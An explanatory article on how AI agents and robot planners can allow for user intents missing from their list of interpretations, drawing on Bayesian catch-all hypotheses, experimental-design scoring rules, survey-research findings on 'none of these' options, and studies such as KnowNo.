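**Results.** Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 300 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 250 puzzles about recognising geometric shapes from drawing code, and 250 questions about dates. They compared it with two earlier conformal methods for language models, CLM and SCOPE-Gen. Neither allows for unseen answers, so the researchers added "everything else" to both. They also gave their own method the same average number of samples. The table shows how often each method had to fall back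 on "everything else":

| Task | Target coverage | New method | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The new method also came within about one percentage point of each coverage target. Its results varied a lot between random splits of the data, and the 16% for arithmetic is plus or minus 14 points. Part of the improvement comes from longer sets, which include more of the sampled answers. The tests used small models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, and each question had one correct answer. They show that the method can handle an unseen answer, but not how it would perform with people's unclear requests.

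### How often the right answer is among those generated

Researchers would need requests with a recorded intent to measure directly how often an agent's list of interpretations includes that intent. Published tests tend to score the final answer or guess instead. Some of their results still give a minimum for this rate, because a model cannot choose an answer it never generated.

Noorani and colleagues count a set as correct if it contains the right answer or "everything else". The share of sets that named the right answer is therefore at least the measured coverage minus the share of sets containing "everything else". For Choudhury and colleagues' guessing game, the equivalent minimum is the share of games in which the agent's final guess, after up to 20 questions, was right.

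| Source | Task | Model | Right answer generated in at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noorani and colleagues | Arithmetic | Mixtral 8x7B | 79% |
| Noorani and colleagues | Shapes | Llama 3 8B | 54% |
| Noorani and colleagues | Dates | Llama 3 8B | 46% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Guess the animal | GPT-4o | 93% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Guess the celebrity | GPT-4o | 86% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Guess the thing | GPT-4o | 64% |
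| Choudhury and colleagues | Guess the thing | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% |

The real figures could be much higher. The minimum for shapes is low partly because the researchers aimed for only 60% coverage, and because a guessing agent can fail even when the right name is on its list. The guessing game also gives the agent far more help than it would have at the start of a conversation, since it can generate new candidates after every answer. Even so, results differ widely between tasks and models, so a rate measured on one does not reliably predict the rate on another.

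Baan and colleagues' results are closer to the problem of intent, though they concern single answers, not lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly for at least one annotated meaning 76% of the time, but for a randomly chosen meaning only 59% of the time. The second figure rose to 69% when the researchers told the model which meaning they had in mind. Without that information, the model often gave an answer that fit a reasonable meaning, but not the one the simulated user intended.

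Baan and colleagues point out that AmbigQA's annotators searched Wikipedia for possible answers and wrote the more specific questions afterwards, so nobody knows what the original searchers meant. A list that covered every annotated meaning could still leave out one that a searcher intended.

### Why people guess too low

Without records, a developer might read the agent's list and guess how much it leaves out. Psychologists have found that people are bad at this. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a problem, in this case a car that fails to start, into branches such as the battery and the fuel system.

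In one version of the experiment, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches, the last of which was "all other problems". Some of them saw a diagram with three major branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen by the number of cars from those branches, but it rose by only about half that much. People who were not mechanics made a larger error. *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

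Later researchers named this error pruning bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not correct fully for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* traces much of the error to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Causes missing from the diagram come to mind less easily. Unclear categories add to the error, because people cannot tell which causes belong under "all other". A developer who reads four sensible interpretations of "clean up the reports folder" may find it just as hard to think that the user might mean the formatting. Someone who uses the reports daily would probably do better, but might still underestimate the chance that the real intent is missing.

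The 1978 experiment also found that people gave a branch more importance when the diagram showed it as two branches. Equal weighting has a similar effect on the agent's list. Deleting duplicates and deleting old files are separate interpretations, so together they start with a probability of 0.5. If the agent had listed them as one interpretation, its starting probability would be one third. An entry for "something else" would count as a single item, however many intents it stood for, so its probability needs to be set separately.

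Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with language models, so it is unclear whether a model would also underestimate how much its own list leaves out. Developers should check such estimates against real cases before using them.

### Choosing a starting probability

No formula gives the right probability for a catch-all, an extra hypothesis meaning "something not on this list". The evidence above does support a practical way of choosing one:

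1. Sample about 20 interpretations independently, group them strictly and calculate the Good-Turing estimate. For the reports folder it is 0.15.
2. Ask separately for varied batches of interpretations, and add any plausible new ones to the list. If many of them never occurred among the independent samples, the model's samples were probably too concentrated, and the estimate deserves less trust.
3. Check the records of similar requests from similar users. Count how many had an intent that later became clear, and in how many of those the first list had left it out. In the earlier example this was 8 out of 40, or 0.2. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.
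4. Start with the higher of the two figures. Without records, set a minimum such as 0.1, even if the Good-Turing estimate is zero, and replace it when enough cases have accumulated.

The minimum of 0.1 is a judgement with no experiment behind it, but the agent needs some minimum because the user's answers cannot correct a weight of zero. Taking the higher figure also treats starting too low as the worse error. If the starting probability is too high, the agent may ask an unnecessary question, but if it is too low, the agent may mistakenly rename a folder full of reports. An agent whose changes are all easy to undo could reasonably start lower.

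Records include only the cases in which the real intent came to light, usually because the user complained, corrected the agent or undid its work. They miss users who quietly fix the folder themselves, so the recorded rate may be too low. The developer should allow for this, for example by asking a random sample of users afterwards whether the agent did what they meant.

For the reports folder, the higher figure is 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the four listed interpretations, so each also starts at 0.2.

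## Giving "something else" a probability when scoring questions

With the catch-all added, the agent has five hypotheses about "clean up the reports folder", each starting at 0.2.

The catch-all also needs a user model, which is harder to supply. To update on the answer to "Should any files be removed?", the agent has to estimate how likely a person with an unlisted intent is to say "no". It can work this out for a listed interpretation, because someone who wants files renamed doesn't want them removed. But "something else" covers every other intent, from correcting the formatting to archiving the whole folder, and people with those intents would give different answers.

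The simplest assumption is that a user whose intent is not among the interpretations is equally likely to give any of the possible answers, so "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5.

### The same conversation with five hypotheses

Suppose the agent still treats answers as certain under the four listed interpretations. The user wants the formatting inside the reports corrected, and truthfully says "no" to each question:

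| Answers so far | Each of the two deletions | Sort | Rename | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "No" to removing files | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Also "no" to moving files | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Also "no" to renaming files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first "no" rules out both deletions, leaves sorting and renaming at 0.2 each, and halves the catch-all to 0.1. These add up to 0.5, so dividing by the sum gives 0.4 each for sorting and renaming and 0.2 for the catch-all.

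Without the catch-all, renaming reached a probability of 1 after two answers, so the agent had no reason to ask anything else. With it, renaming reaches only 0.8, and an agent that waits for 0.95 asks a third question. The "no" that used to make Bayes' rule divide by zero now moves all the probability to "something else", so the agent learns that its list is wrong before it changes any files. But an agent that acts at 0.8 would still rename everything, so the catch-all only helps if the threshold for acting is high enough.

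The catch-all's weight rises only when the user gives an answer that is more probable under the catch-all than under the agent's overall prediction. Each of the first two "no" answers had a probability of 0.5 under both, so the weight stayed at 0.2. The third "no" still had a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all but only 0.1 under the agent's overall prediction, so the weight grew fivefold, from 0.2 to 1. Under this assumption, the agent learns nothing about a missing intent from questions that split the possibilities evenly, which EIG favours. It gets that evidence by checking a conclusion it is already fairly sure of.

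Once the catch-all has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero and every question scores zero, even though the agent doesn't know what the user wants. The agent should then stop choosing among the four interpretations, generate new ones, and give them some of the catch-all's probability.

### Other ways to predict an unknown user's answers

Giving "yes" and "no" equal chances under the catch-all is a crude guess. Any one action is irrelevant to most of the things a vague request could mean, so most users with an unlisted intent would probably say "no" to moving files and "no" to renaming them. If the catch-all gives each "no" a probability of 0.8, its own probability rises to 0.39 after two "no" answers, instead of 0.2. A developer with records can instead estimate the chance of a "no" from how users answered when the list had missed their intent. Eight such cases, as in the earlier example,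 would give only a rough estimate.

The language model can also predict the answer with no interpretation in the prompt. This prediction draws on the model's general information about people. Unlike a coin flip, it would make "no" a very likely answer to "Should the reports be translated into French?" But the model may base its prediction for a typical user on the same few interpretations it listed. If its prediction equals the average prediction of the listed interpretations, each answer multiplies the catch-all and the rest of the list by the same factor, so the catch-all's weight never changes. This is most likely when the prompt includes the conversation so far, because the model's prediction then follows the list as it narrows.

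A developer might instead give every answer a fixed low probability, such as 0.1, under "something else". That can be reasonable for free-text replies, where any particular reply is improbable. For a yes/no question, it makes the probability of "something else" fall by a large factor whenever a listed interpretation predicts the answer. The two answers' probabilities also add up to only 0.2, so the agent can't calculate EIG unless it assigns the remaining 0.8 to a third outcome, such as a reply that is neither "yes" nor "no".

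The table shows the catch-all's probability under each choice, given a starting value of 0.2. The rows for the model's prediction assume that the prediction matches the average over the model's own list.

| Probability of "no" under the catch-all | Answers certain, after two "no" answers | 5% slips, after three "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each time | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 each time | 0.39 | 0.74 |
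| Model's prediction from the request and the conversation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model's prediction from the request alone | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 each time | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the agent treats answers as certain, the third "no" moves all the probability to the catch-all under almost any choice, because every other interpretation has been ruled out. The choice matters much more once the agent allows for mistaken answers. At 0.1, the agent would think it more likely that the user had misspoken than that its list was incomplete.

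Equal chances are a sensible default when there are no records. The developer can use the model's prediction instead for questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way.

### How the scores change

The catch-all affects the EIG of every question. The table compares the scores at the start of the conversation, with equal chances under the catch-all and certain answers otherwise:

| Question | Four interpretations at 0.25 | With a catch-all at 0.2 |
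|---|---|---|
| "Should any files be removed?" | 1 bit | 0.80 bits |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" | 0.81 bits | 0.68 bits |
| "Is what you want one of these four things?" | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| "Should anything inside the files change?" | 0 bits | 0.27 bits |

The removal question's EIG falls by 0.2 bits. The agent still predicts "yes" and "no" with equal probability, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. But one user in five now has an unlisted intent, and the agent couldn't predict their answer even if it knew that. The answer's entropy is 1 bit for those users, or 0.2 bits averaged over all users, and the EIG formula subtracts this average.

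The question about the files' contents now has a positive score, 0.27 bits, because the agent expects a "yes" with probability 0.1 (half of the catch-all's 0.2). But "Should the reports be translated into French?" gets the same score, since all four interpretations predict "no" to it too. The agent can't tell a promising question from a silly one if it treats the catch-all's answer to each as a coin flip. If it instead uses the model's prediction for the French question, and that prediction is a 1% chance of "yes", the score drops below 0.01 bits.

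With the catch-all at 0.2, the removal question scores slightly higher than the question about the list, so the agent asks it first. It then asks about moving files, which also scores 0.8 once the deletion interpretations are ruled out. After two "no" answers, only renaming and the catch-all remain. "Should files be renamed?" scores 0.27 bits, because someone who wants the formatting corrected might like new names too. "Is renaming the files what you meant?" scores 0.72, because nobody with an unlisted intent should say "yes" to it. The agent asks the second question, gets a "no", and leaves the files alone.

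### When to ask about the list itself

How large must the catch-all be before the agent should ask about the list first? Call its probability p. The listed interpretations share the remaining 1 − p. Let y be the total weight of those that predict a "yes" to some question. Half the users with unlisted intents also say "yes", so the agent predicts "yes" with probability y + p/2. The subtracted average is p × 1 bit, because only the catch-all leaves the answer uncertain. The score is therefore:

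EIG = H(y + p/2) − p

Here H is the binary entropy, the entropy of an event with two outcomes. It peaks at 1 bit when both outcomes have a probability of 0.5, which happens when y is half of 1 − p. The best question therefore still splits the listed interpretations evenly, and it scores 1 − p bits.

"Is it one of these four?" has a certain answer under every hypothesis, including the catch-all. Nothing is subtracted, so it earns the full binary entropy of p:

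H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

| Catch-all's probability | Best splitting question | "Is it one of these?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.80 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.23 | 0.77 bits | 0.78 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.70 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.50 bits | 1 bit |

The two scores are equal at p = 0.227, which has to be found numerically. Above that, asking about the list earns more.

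The derivation assumes that questions are yes/no, that each listed interpretation determines the answer, and that the question splits the listed interpretations evenly. Small departures from these assumptions move the crossing point only slightly. If every answer has a 5% chance of being a mistake, it moves to about 0.24. With three equally likely interpretations, which no question can split in half, it is about 0.21. When only one listed interpretation is left, asking whether it is what the user meant scores higher at any p.

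Two other assumptions matter more, and correcting them would move the threshold in opposite directions. The first is that answers from users with unlisted intents are pure noise. But a user who wants the formatting corrected will say "no" to removing files, and the agent can use that answer to rule out unsuitable ideas when it generates new interpretations. So 1 − p understates the value of the splitting question, which suggests a higher threshold.

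The second assumption is that only the next question counts. Suppose the agent won't act until the user has confirmed what they meant. If it starts by splitting the list, every user answers two splitting questions and a confirming one, three in total. If it starts with "Is it one of these four?", a user with an unlisted intent answers only that question, and the others answer it plus two splitting questions. With p at 0.2, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, or 2.6 questions. Asking about the list first therefore saves questions at any p above zero, although reading four options takes longer than answering one narrow question. The 0.23 threshold is best used as a rule of thumb for an agent that scores one question at a time. Including an option such as "none of these" can combine both kinds of question.

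### The objection that "something else" predicts nothing

The agent doesn't know how a user whose intent it can't name would answer a question, and this kind of problem is an old one in statistics and philosophy. In a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces, George Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of hypotheses, and that nobody can write a complete list. Leonard Savage, a leading defender of Bayesian methods, answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else", but he admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be vague, "an unpleasant reality". Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". His point was that nobody knows.

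Barnard also objected that probabilities calculated from different lists aren't comparable. A one-third probability that a penny is fair may not justify the same action if it was calculated against a different set of alternatives. This is a problem for any agent with a fixed threshold, because a probability of 0.95 for renaming means much less if the list left out what most people who type the request want. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, replied that all probabilities are conditional on something, and that he would include a brilliant new hypothesis if somebody thought of one tomorrow. That approach works better for a scientist who can revise a conclusion later than for an agent about to rename a folder of reports.

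The philosopher Abner Shimony named the catch-all in 1970, according to Salmon's *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990). Shimony wanted scientists to stay open to new ideas. His central rule, which he restates in *Vindication*, is that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance. But he advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him in *New theory about old evidence* (2016). Scientists judge a theory's starting probability partly by comparing it with other theories, and the catch-all has no content to compare.

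Salmon found the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. He therefore compared theories only with each other. Bayes' rule divides the weight of every hypothesis by the same total, so that total, which includes the catch-all, cancels in the ratio of any two listed hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn reach a similar result by writing undetermined symbols for the catch-all's probability and its predictions. This approach would let the agent conclude that renaming fits the answers better than sorting does. It wouldn't let the agent decide whether to rename the files, since that depends on how renaming compares with everything the agent hasn't listed.

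Wenmackers and Romeijn's example shows the difference. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected with Salmonella in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. If she initially thought the two kitchens equally likely, the careless one is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even in a careless kitchen, the chance of five positives was only about 0.03%, so she suspects that the test strips are contaminated.

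Even a rough probability for the catch-all would have led her there, but the ratio alone would not. Suppose she had given "something else" a starting probability of 1% and assumed that, if it were true, each test had a 50% chance of coming out positive. After five positives, the catch-all's probability would be 66%. If she had assumed a 30% chance instead, it would be 13%. These figures are very different, but either would justify trying a new packet of strips before closing the restaurant.

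Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, give a general reason for this. Leaving out unknown theories is safe only if one is sure none of them would explain the observation, or if at least one known theory makes the observation reasonably likely. They add that very surprising observations in the history of science often meet neither condition.

Leaving out the catch-all gives it a probability of zero, so the agent can't avoid choosing a number. The agent's problem is also easier than the scientist's, because Salmon was thinking of theories that nobody had yet conceived, whereas users' intents are mostly ordinary and many recur. A developer can find out how earlier users with unlisted intents answered.

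The agent also needs to estimate the catch-all's figure only precisely enough to choose its next action. Suppose it acts only at a probability of 0.95 or higher and has heard two "no" answers. If each "no" has a probability of 0.3 under the catch-all, renaming has a probability of 0.92. If each "no" has a probability of 0.8, renaming drops to 0.61. The agent should ask another question in both cases, so it doesn't need a more exact figure. With a threshold of 0.8 the figure would matter, because renaming would qualify only if the figure were 0.5 or lower. A borderline result like this is a reason to check with the user.

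Savage expected the probability of "something else" to be very small in most cases. In a comment below the transcript, Error Statistics objects that a catch-all that starts low might take a long time to grow large enough to prompt a search for new theories. The reports folder example shows this delay. Suppose the agent assumes a 5% chance that an answer is wrong, treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely under the catch-all, and keeps asking its three questions in turn. If every answer is "no", a catch-all that starts at 0.2 passes 0.5 at the sixth answer, while one that starts at 0.01 passes it at the fifteenth.

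### Scoring rules that allow for a wrong model

Some researchers in experimental design allow for a wrong model without using a catch-all. Catanach and Das propose Expected Discriminatory Information (EDI) for telling the current model from an alternative. EDI is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the results the alternative predicts and the results the current model predicts. Because it compares only predicted results, the two models need not share the same unknowns. EDI therefore works for an intent that isn't on the list, unlike their measure of information gained or lost.

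Here, the current model is the agent's four listed interpretations together, and the results are the user's answers. The table gives the EDI of three questions under two possible alternatives, assuming a 5% slip rate. Under the first, the user wants the formatting corrected. Under the second, the user is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to any question.

| Question | Against "correct the formatting" | Against random answers |
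|---|---|---|
| "Should any files be removed?" | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" | 0.25 bits | 0.16 bits |
| "Should anything inside the files change?" | 3.82 bits | 1.20 bits |

EDI scores the question about the files' contents far higher. But if the agent had thought of correcting the formatting as an alternative, it could have added it to the list. Using random answers doesn't require the agent to think of an alternative, but it brings back the problem with the French question, which would also score 1.20 bits. EDI rewards any question on which the listed interpretations agree, so the agent needs another way to find the relevant questions.

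A question with a high EDI also may not help to choose between the listed interpretations, so Catanach and Das balance EDI against EIG. In one of their simulations, an engineer tracks a weight on a spring without knowing that a second weight hangs beyond it. Measuring only the first weight's speed gives the highest EIG, but measuring a mixture of speed and position gives a better chance of detecting the second weight. The engineer doesn't know the true model when choosing what to measure, so Catanach and Das average EDI over a range of possible stiffnesses for one of the springs. An agent could similarly average EDI over several unlisted intents, if it could generate them.

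*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing an experiment as a game against an opponent, "nature". The experimenter chooses an experiment, and nature chooses the real source of the data to make that experiment as uninformative as possible. Nature's choice can differ from the experimenter's model by at most a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best experiment is the one with the highest information gain in the worst case, hence "maximin".

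They prove that the solution replaces EIG with a related quantity, Sibson's α-mutual information, where α is between 0 and 1 and represents trust in the model. As α approaches 1, the score becomes ordinary EIG, and as α approaches 0, every experiment's score approaches zero. The experimenter also updates more cautiously, raising each likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' rule. With 5% slips and α at 0.5, two "no" answers would bring the probability of renaming to 0.59 instead of the earlier 0.86.

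That delays false convergence, but it doesn't reveal the missing intent. Nature can change the probabilities of the listed interpretations and make users answer oddly, but the budget rules out anything the model gives zero probability, including every unlisted intent. The question about the files' contents therefore still scores zero at any α. The maximin rule helps with a wrong user model.

The experiments fit that reading. Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated two tasks: fitting a straight line to data with more extreme errors than the model assumed, and comparing two versions of a product when results varied more than the model assumed. In both, the standard method was overconfident and a lower α gave better-calibrated beliefs. The typical error fell by about a third in the product comparison (from 0.106 to 0.071) but by only about 4% in the line-fitting. In both tasks, the true values were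 among the possibilities the model included.

Neither set of experiments involved clarifying questions. Catanach and Das tested their measures on the spring system and on a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft. Their results can't show whether EDI would help an agent that gets both its alternatives and its questions from a language model.

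## Letting the user say "none of these"

An agent can also offer the catch-all to the user as an answer, by adding a choice such as "something else" or a free-text field beside the answers it has listed. A user whose intent is missing can then pick that option and explain. Adding it takes almost no effort, but it only helps if people use it, and survey researchers have found that many people who need such an option don't choose it.

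### What a list of alternatives takes for granted

Suppose a user wants the formatting inside some reports corrected, and the agent asks "Should I sort the files into folders or rename them?" A question that lists alternatives presupposes that one of them holds, so the user can only answer accurately by rejecting the question, as in "Neither, I meant the text inside the reports". A cooperative user may instead assume that the agent has listed everything it can do, decide that consistent names are the closest thing to consistent formatting, and say "rename".

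Krosnick's *Survey Research* (1999) reviews evidence that people interpret a question and its answer choices partly through the norms of everyday conversation. Speakers follow conventions about what to mention and what to leave out, so listeners draw conclusions from both. To a user who follows these conventions, a list of options that omits formatting suggests that formatting isn't available.

The same user would probably answer three versions of the question like this:

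| Question | Answer | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Should any files be removed?" | "No" | Sorting or renaming is likely |
| "Should I sort the files or rename them?" | "Rename them" | Renaming is likely |
| "Should I sort the files, rename them, or do something else?" | "Something else: fix the formatting in the reports" | The list was incomplete |

A truthful answer to the yes/no question doesn't reveal that the user's intent is missing from the agent's interpretations. The either/or question is worse because the user appears to endorse an interpretation they never had in mind.

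An escape option also makes a question more informative. With the four interpretations and the catch-all each at probability 0.2, a question that offers all four and "something else" has five equally likely answers. If users always pick the answer that fits, the question yields log2(5), or 2.32, bits of information, compared with 0.80 for the removal question.

### What survey researchers found when answers were missing from the list

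Survey researchers call a question closed if it comes with a list of answers, and open if people reply in their own words. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment that Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1979. Both versions began by saying that the next question was about work. One group then heard that people look for different things in a job, and answered "What would you most prefer in a job?" in their own words. The other group chose what they most preferred from five answers on a card. The researchers sorted the free answers into matching categories:

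| Answer on the card | Closed question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short working hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| None of these | about 1% | nearly 60% |

Many of the free answers were about enjoyable work, job satisfaction or working conditions, none of which was on the card. Yet only about 1% of the people who saw the card gave an answer outside it, so the list looked complete from the closed answers alone.

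Schuman and Presser suspected that they had written a poor list, so they rewrote it using the free answers and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words, partly because the researchers also wanted to keep categories that mattered to their theory.

The two forms also led to different conclusions about the respondents. In the first experiment, men seemed more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered freely. If a developer sets an agent's starting weights from the buttons that past users pressed, those weights could be distorted in a similar way.

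Open questions can miss answers that people agree with but wouldn't have thought of. In another Schuman and Presser question, about what best prepares children for life, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list but only 4.6% named it unprompted, according to *Other Problems with Polls*, a page from an online psychology textbook. Listing interpretations can therefore help a user who hasn't thought the request through. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) archives the data from over 200 such experiments in 34 surveys, which also covered the order of answers and the handling of "don't know".

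### An "other" choice only partly corrects a bad list

Pew Research Center ran a similar comparison after the 2008 US presidential election, asking "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" Some people answered freely, while others heard a list of five issues and could volunteer one that wasn't on it. According to QuestionPro, a survey software company, 43% of those who answered freely named something outside the five, compared with 8% of those who heard the list.

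If the two groups had similar views, only about one in five people with an unlisted answer (8 ÷ 43) gave it, and the rest chose a listed one. Krosnick likewise concludes from other experiments that people generally ignore the chance to volunteer an answer and pick a listed one, even when the best answer is missing. A closed question therefore works well only if its list is comprehensive, which he says is hard to ensure.

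An explicit "none of these" option probably works better than just allowing users to volunteer that answer. Kalton and Schuman report that when researchers asked about proposed laws that few people, if any, could have known about, 30% gave an opinion. Explicitly offering "no opinion" cut that to 10% or less. "No opinion" isn't the same as "something else", but in both cases people accepted the question's terms until the wording offered an alternative.

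This matters for how an agent should update on a listed answer. Call the share of users with a missing intent who take the escape option u. The others choose a listed answer, and so do all the users whose intent is on the list. The next table shows the catch-all's probability after a user picks "rename the files" from the four interpretations and "something else", starting from 0.2:

| Share who take the escape option (u) | If the others spread evenly over the list | If the others all pick "rename" |
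|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.44 |

In the bottom row, which matches the election survey, choosing "rename" hardly lowers the chance that the real intent is missing. If renaming is the nearest option for everyone with an unlisted intent, choosing it more than doubles that chance. At u = 20% with an even spread, the five-way question also scores lower, at 1.70 bits instead of 2.32. An agent that assumes everyone uses "none of these" correctly would set the catch-all to zero after any listed answer, and so return to the closed-world assumption after one click.

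The follow-up questions to a random sample of users that help set the starting probability can also give a developer an estimate of u.

### How far a user resembles a survey respondent

A user who wants a folder cleaned up differs from a survey respondent, mostly in ways that favour the agent. The user usually had an intent before the agent asked, whereas respondents often form a view on the spot. Kalton and Schuman distinguish factual questions, which have a true answer for each person, from opinion questions, which may not. Asking about a request with a definite goal is closer to asking a factual question, while all the experiments above asked about values or opinions. The user also has to live with the result, so they have a reason to object if the agent is about to rename their reports.

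Other differences could make users less careful. They delegated the task to save effort, and typing an explanation takes more effort than pressing a button. Pew Research Center notes that choosing from a list is much easier and quicker than composing an answer and typing it on a phone, and that more people skip open questions than closed ones. A user with only a vague wish for a tidier folder is in much the same position as a survey respondent and may accept whatever the agent proposes.

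The survey figures are therefore best used as a warning of how large the error could be. An agent's users might choose the escape option far more often than one time in five, but a developer should check before assuming so.

### KnowNo, a robot planner with an unlisted option

The device entered language-model planning with KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. A person gives a robot an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. KnowNo then works as follows:

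1. A language model writes four different candidate actions, labelled A to D. The system always appends a fifth, "E) an option not listed here".
2. The model sees all five as a multiple-choice question. Its probability for each letter becomes its confidence in that option.
3. Conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier, sets a cut-off from past cases with known answers. Options at or above the cut-off form the prediction set.
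4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. If it has several, the robot presents them and asks the person to choose.

For the reports folder, suppose the model's confidence is 0.40 in deleting duplicates, 0.10 in deleting old files, 0.25 in sorting, 0.15 in renaming and 0.10 in E, "none of these". With a cut-off of 0.12, the agent offers only deleting duplicates, sorting and renaming. A user who wants the formatting corrected has no suitable choice and, in Ren and colleagues' set-up, halts the operation. With a cut-off of 0.08, the agent offers all five options, and the user picks E and supplies the right action.

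Adding option E to the candidates therefore doesn't ensure that the person sees it. Whether they do depends on the calibration, which in turn depends on how confident the model was in E in past cases where E was correct.

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of new tasks, such as 85%, with 99% confidence over the calibration sample. A task whose right action is unlisted counts as a success if E is in the set, because the person then provides the action. A planner that always wrote four useless options could therefore still meet the target by always including E, with the person doing all the planning.

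This guarantee is only an average, like Noorani and colleagues'. If the right action is unlisted in 10% of tasks, a robot could fail on all of those and still succeed on 85% of tasks overall, provided it succeeds on about 94% of the others. A set that contains only E needs its own rule because E has no action to carry out, and the sensible rule is to ask the person what they want.

Ren and colleagues say that their guarantee requires people to provide help faithfully, and that future work could model human error. The survey results suggest that people may make one such error by picking a listed option when none is right. If the right action is unlisted in 20% of tasks, "none of these" (E) is always in the set, and only one person in five picks it when they should, the robot does the wrong thing in 16% of tasks. That already misses an 85% success target, even if the robot makes no other mistakes.

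### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues mainly compared their method with Simple Set, which adds options in order of the model's confidence until their total confidence passes a target. They adjusted Simple Set so that both methods planned correctly equally often, then compared how much help each needed. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a person's preferences. In another, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

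| Test | Method | Plans correct | Asked for help | Average options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps | 1.72 |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% of steps | 2.04 |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | never | – |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of tasks | 2.22 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 81% of tasks | 2.38 |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | never | – |

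KnowNo reached the same accuracy with 14 percentage points fewer requests for help in both tests. These figures combine all the tasks, so they don't show how the robot did when the right action was missing from its own four options.

When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the new model strongly favoured the letters D and E and avoided A and B, whatever the options were. Since E always means "not listed", this bias made a missing action look more likely regardless of the instruction. Calibration compensated for the bias and the planner still met its target, but the robot needed help in 86% of the kitchen tasks instead of 67%. A model's confidence in "none of these" should therefore not be used directly as the probability that the right action is missing from the list.

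They also asked the model the same question 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and used each option's share of the votes as its confidence. Sometimes the correct option got no votes, so its confidence was zero. Beyond a certain point, letting the robot ask for more help didn't improve its success rate.

### What later work has changed

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) keeps the multiple-choice format and the conformal cut-off but has the model reason before it scores the options. The method first builds a store of 400 example tasks, each with a written explanation of why certain options were right. For a new instruction, the system adds the three most similar examples to the prompt.

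They also criticise the way KnowNo measures success. If a person asks for a soda and the prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot counts as successful and as having asked for help, even though the apple made no sense as an option. They therefore measure how often the set exactly matches the valid options, how often the robot asks when the instruction is clear, and how often it is certain but wrong. The last measure, which they call the overstep rate, would include cases where the robot confidently acts on a listed interpretation when the real intent is not on the list.

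The guarantee they state covers a set selected from the plans the model generated. It extends to a missing plan only if one of the options stands for "none of the others". Noorani and colleagues' "everything else" element, described earlier, addresses this. Its score depends on the estimated missing mass, so a model's bias toward a particular letter can't affect it.

### How agents' question tools handle free text

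Coding agents now have dedicated tools for asking multiple-choice questions, and their developers provide the "none of these" option separately from the choices the model writes. Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models includes one called AskUserQuestion. Claude writes one to four questions with two to four options each, and the developer's application displays them. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that these options won't always cover what the user wants, and advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts text and to return what the user typed, not the word "Other". An application can also let the user dismiss the question and type a general reply, which Claude receives in place of the answers.

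In this design the application's developer has to build the escape option. If they leave it out, the user sees only what Claude listed.

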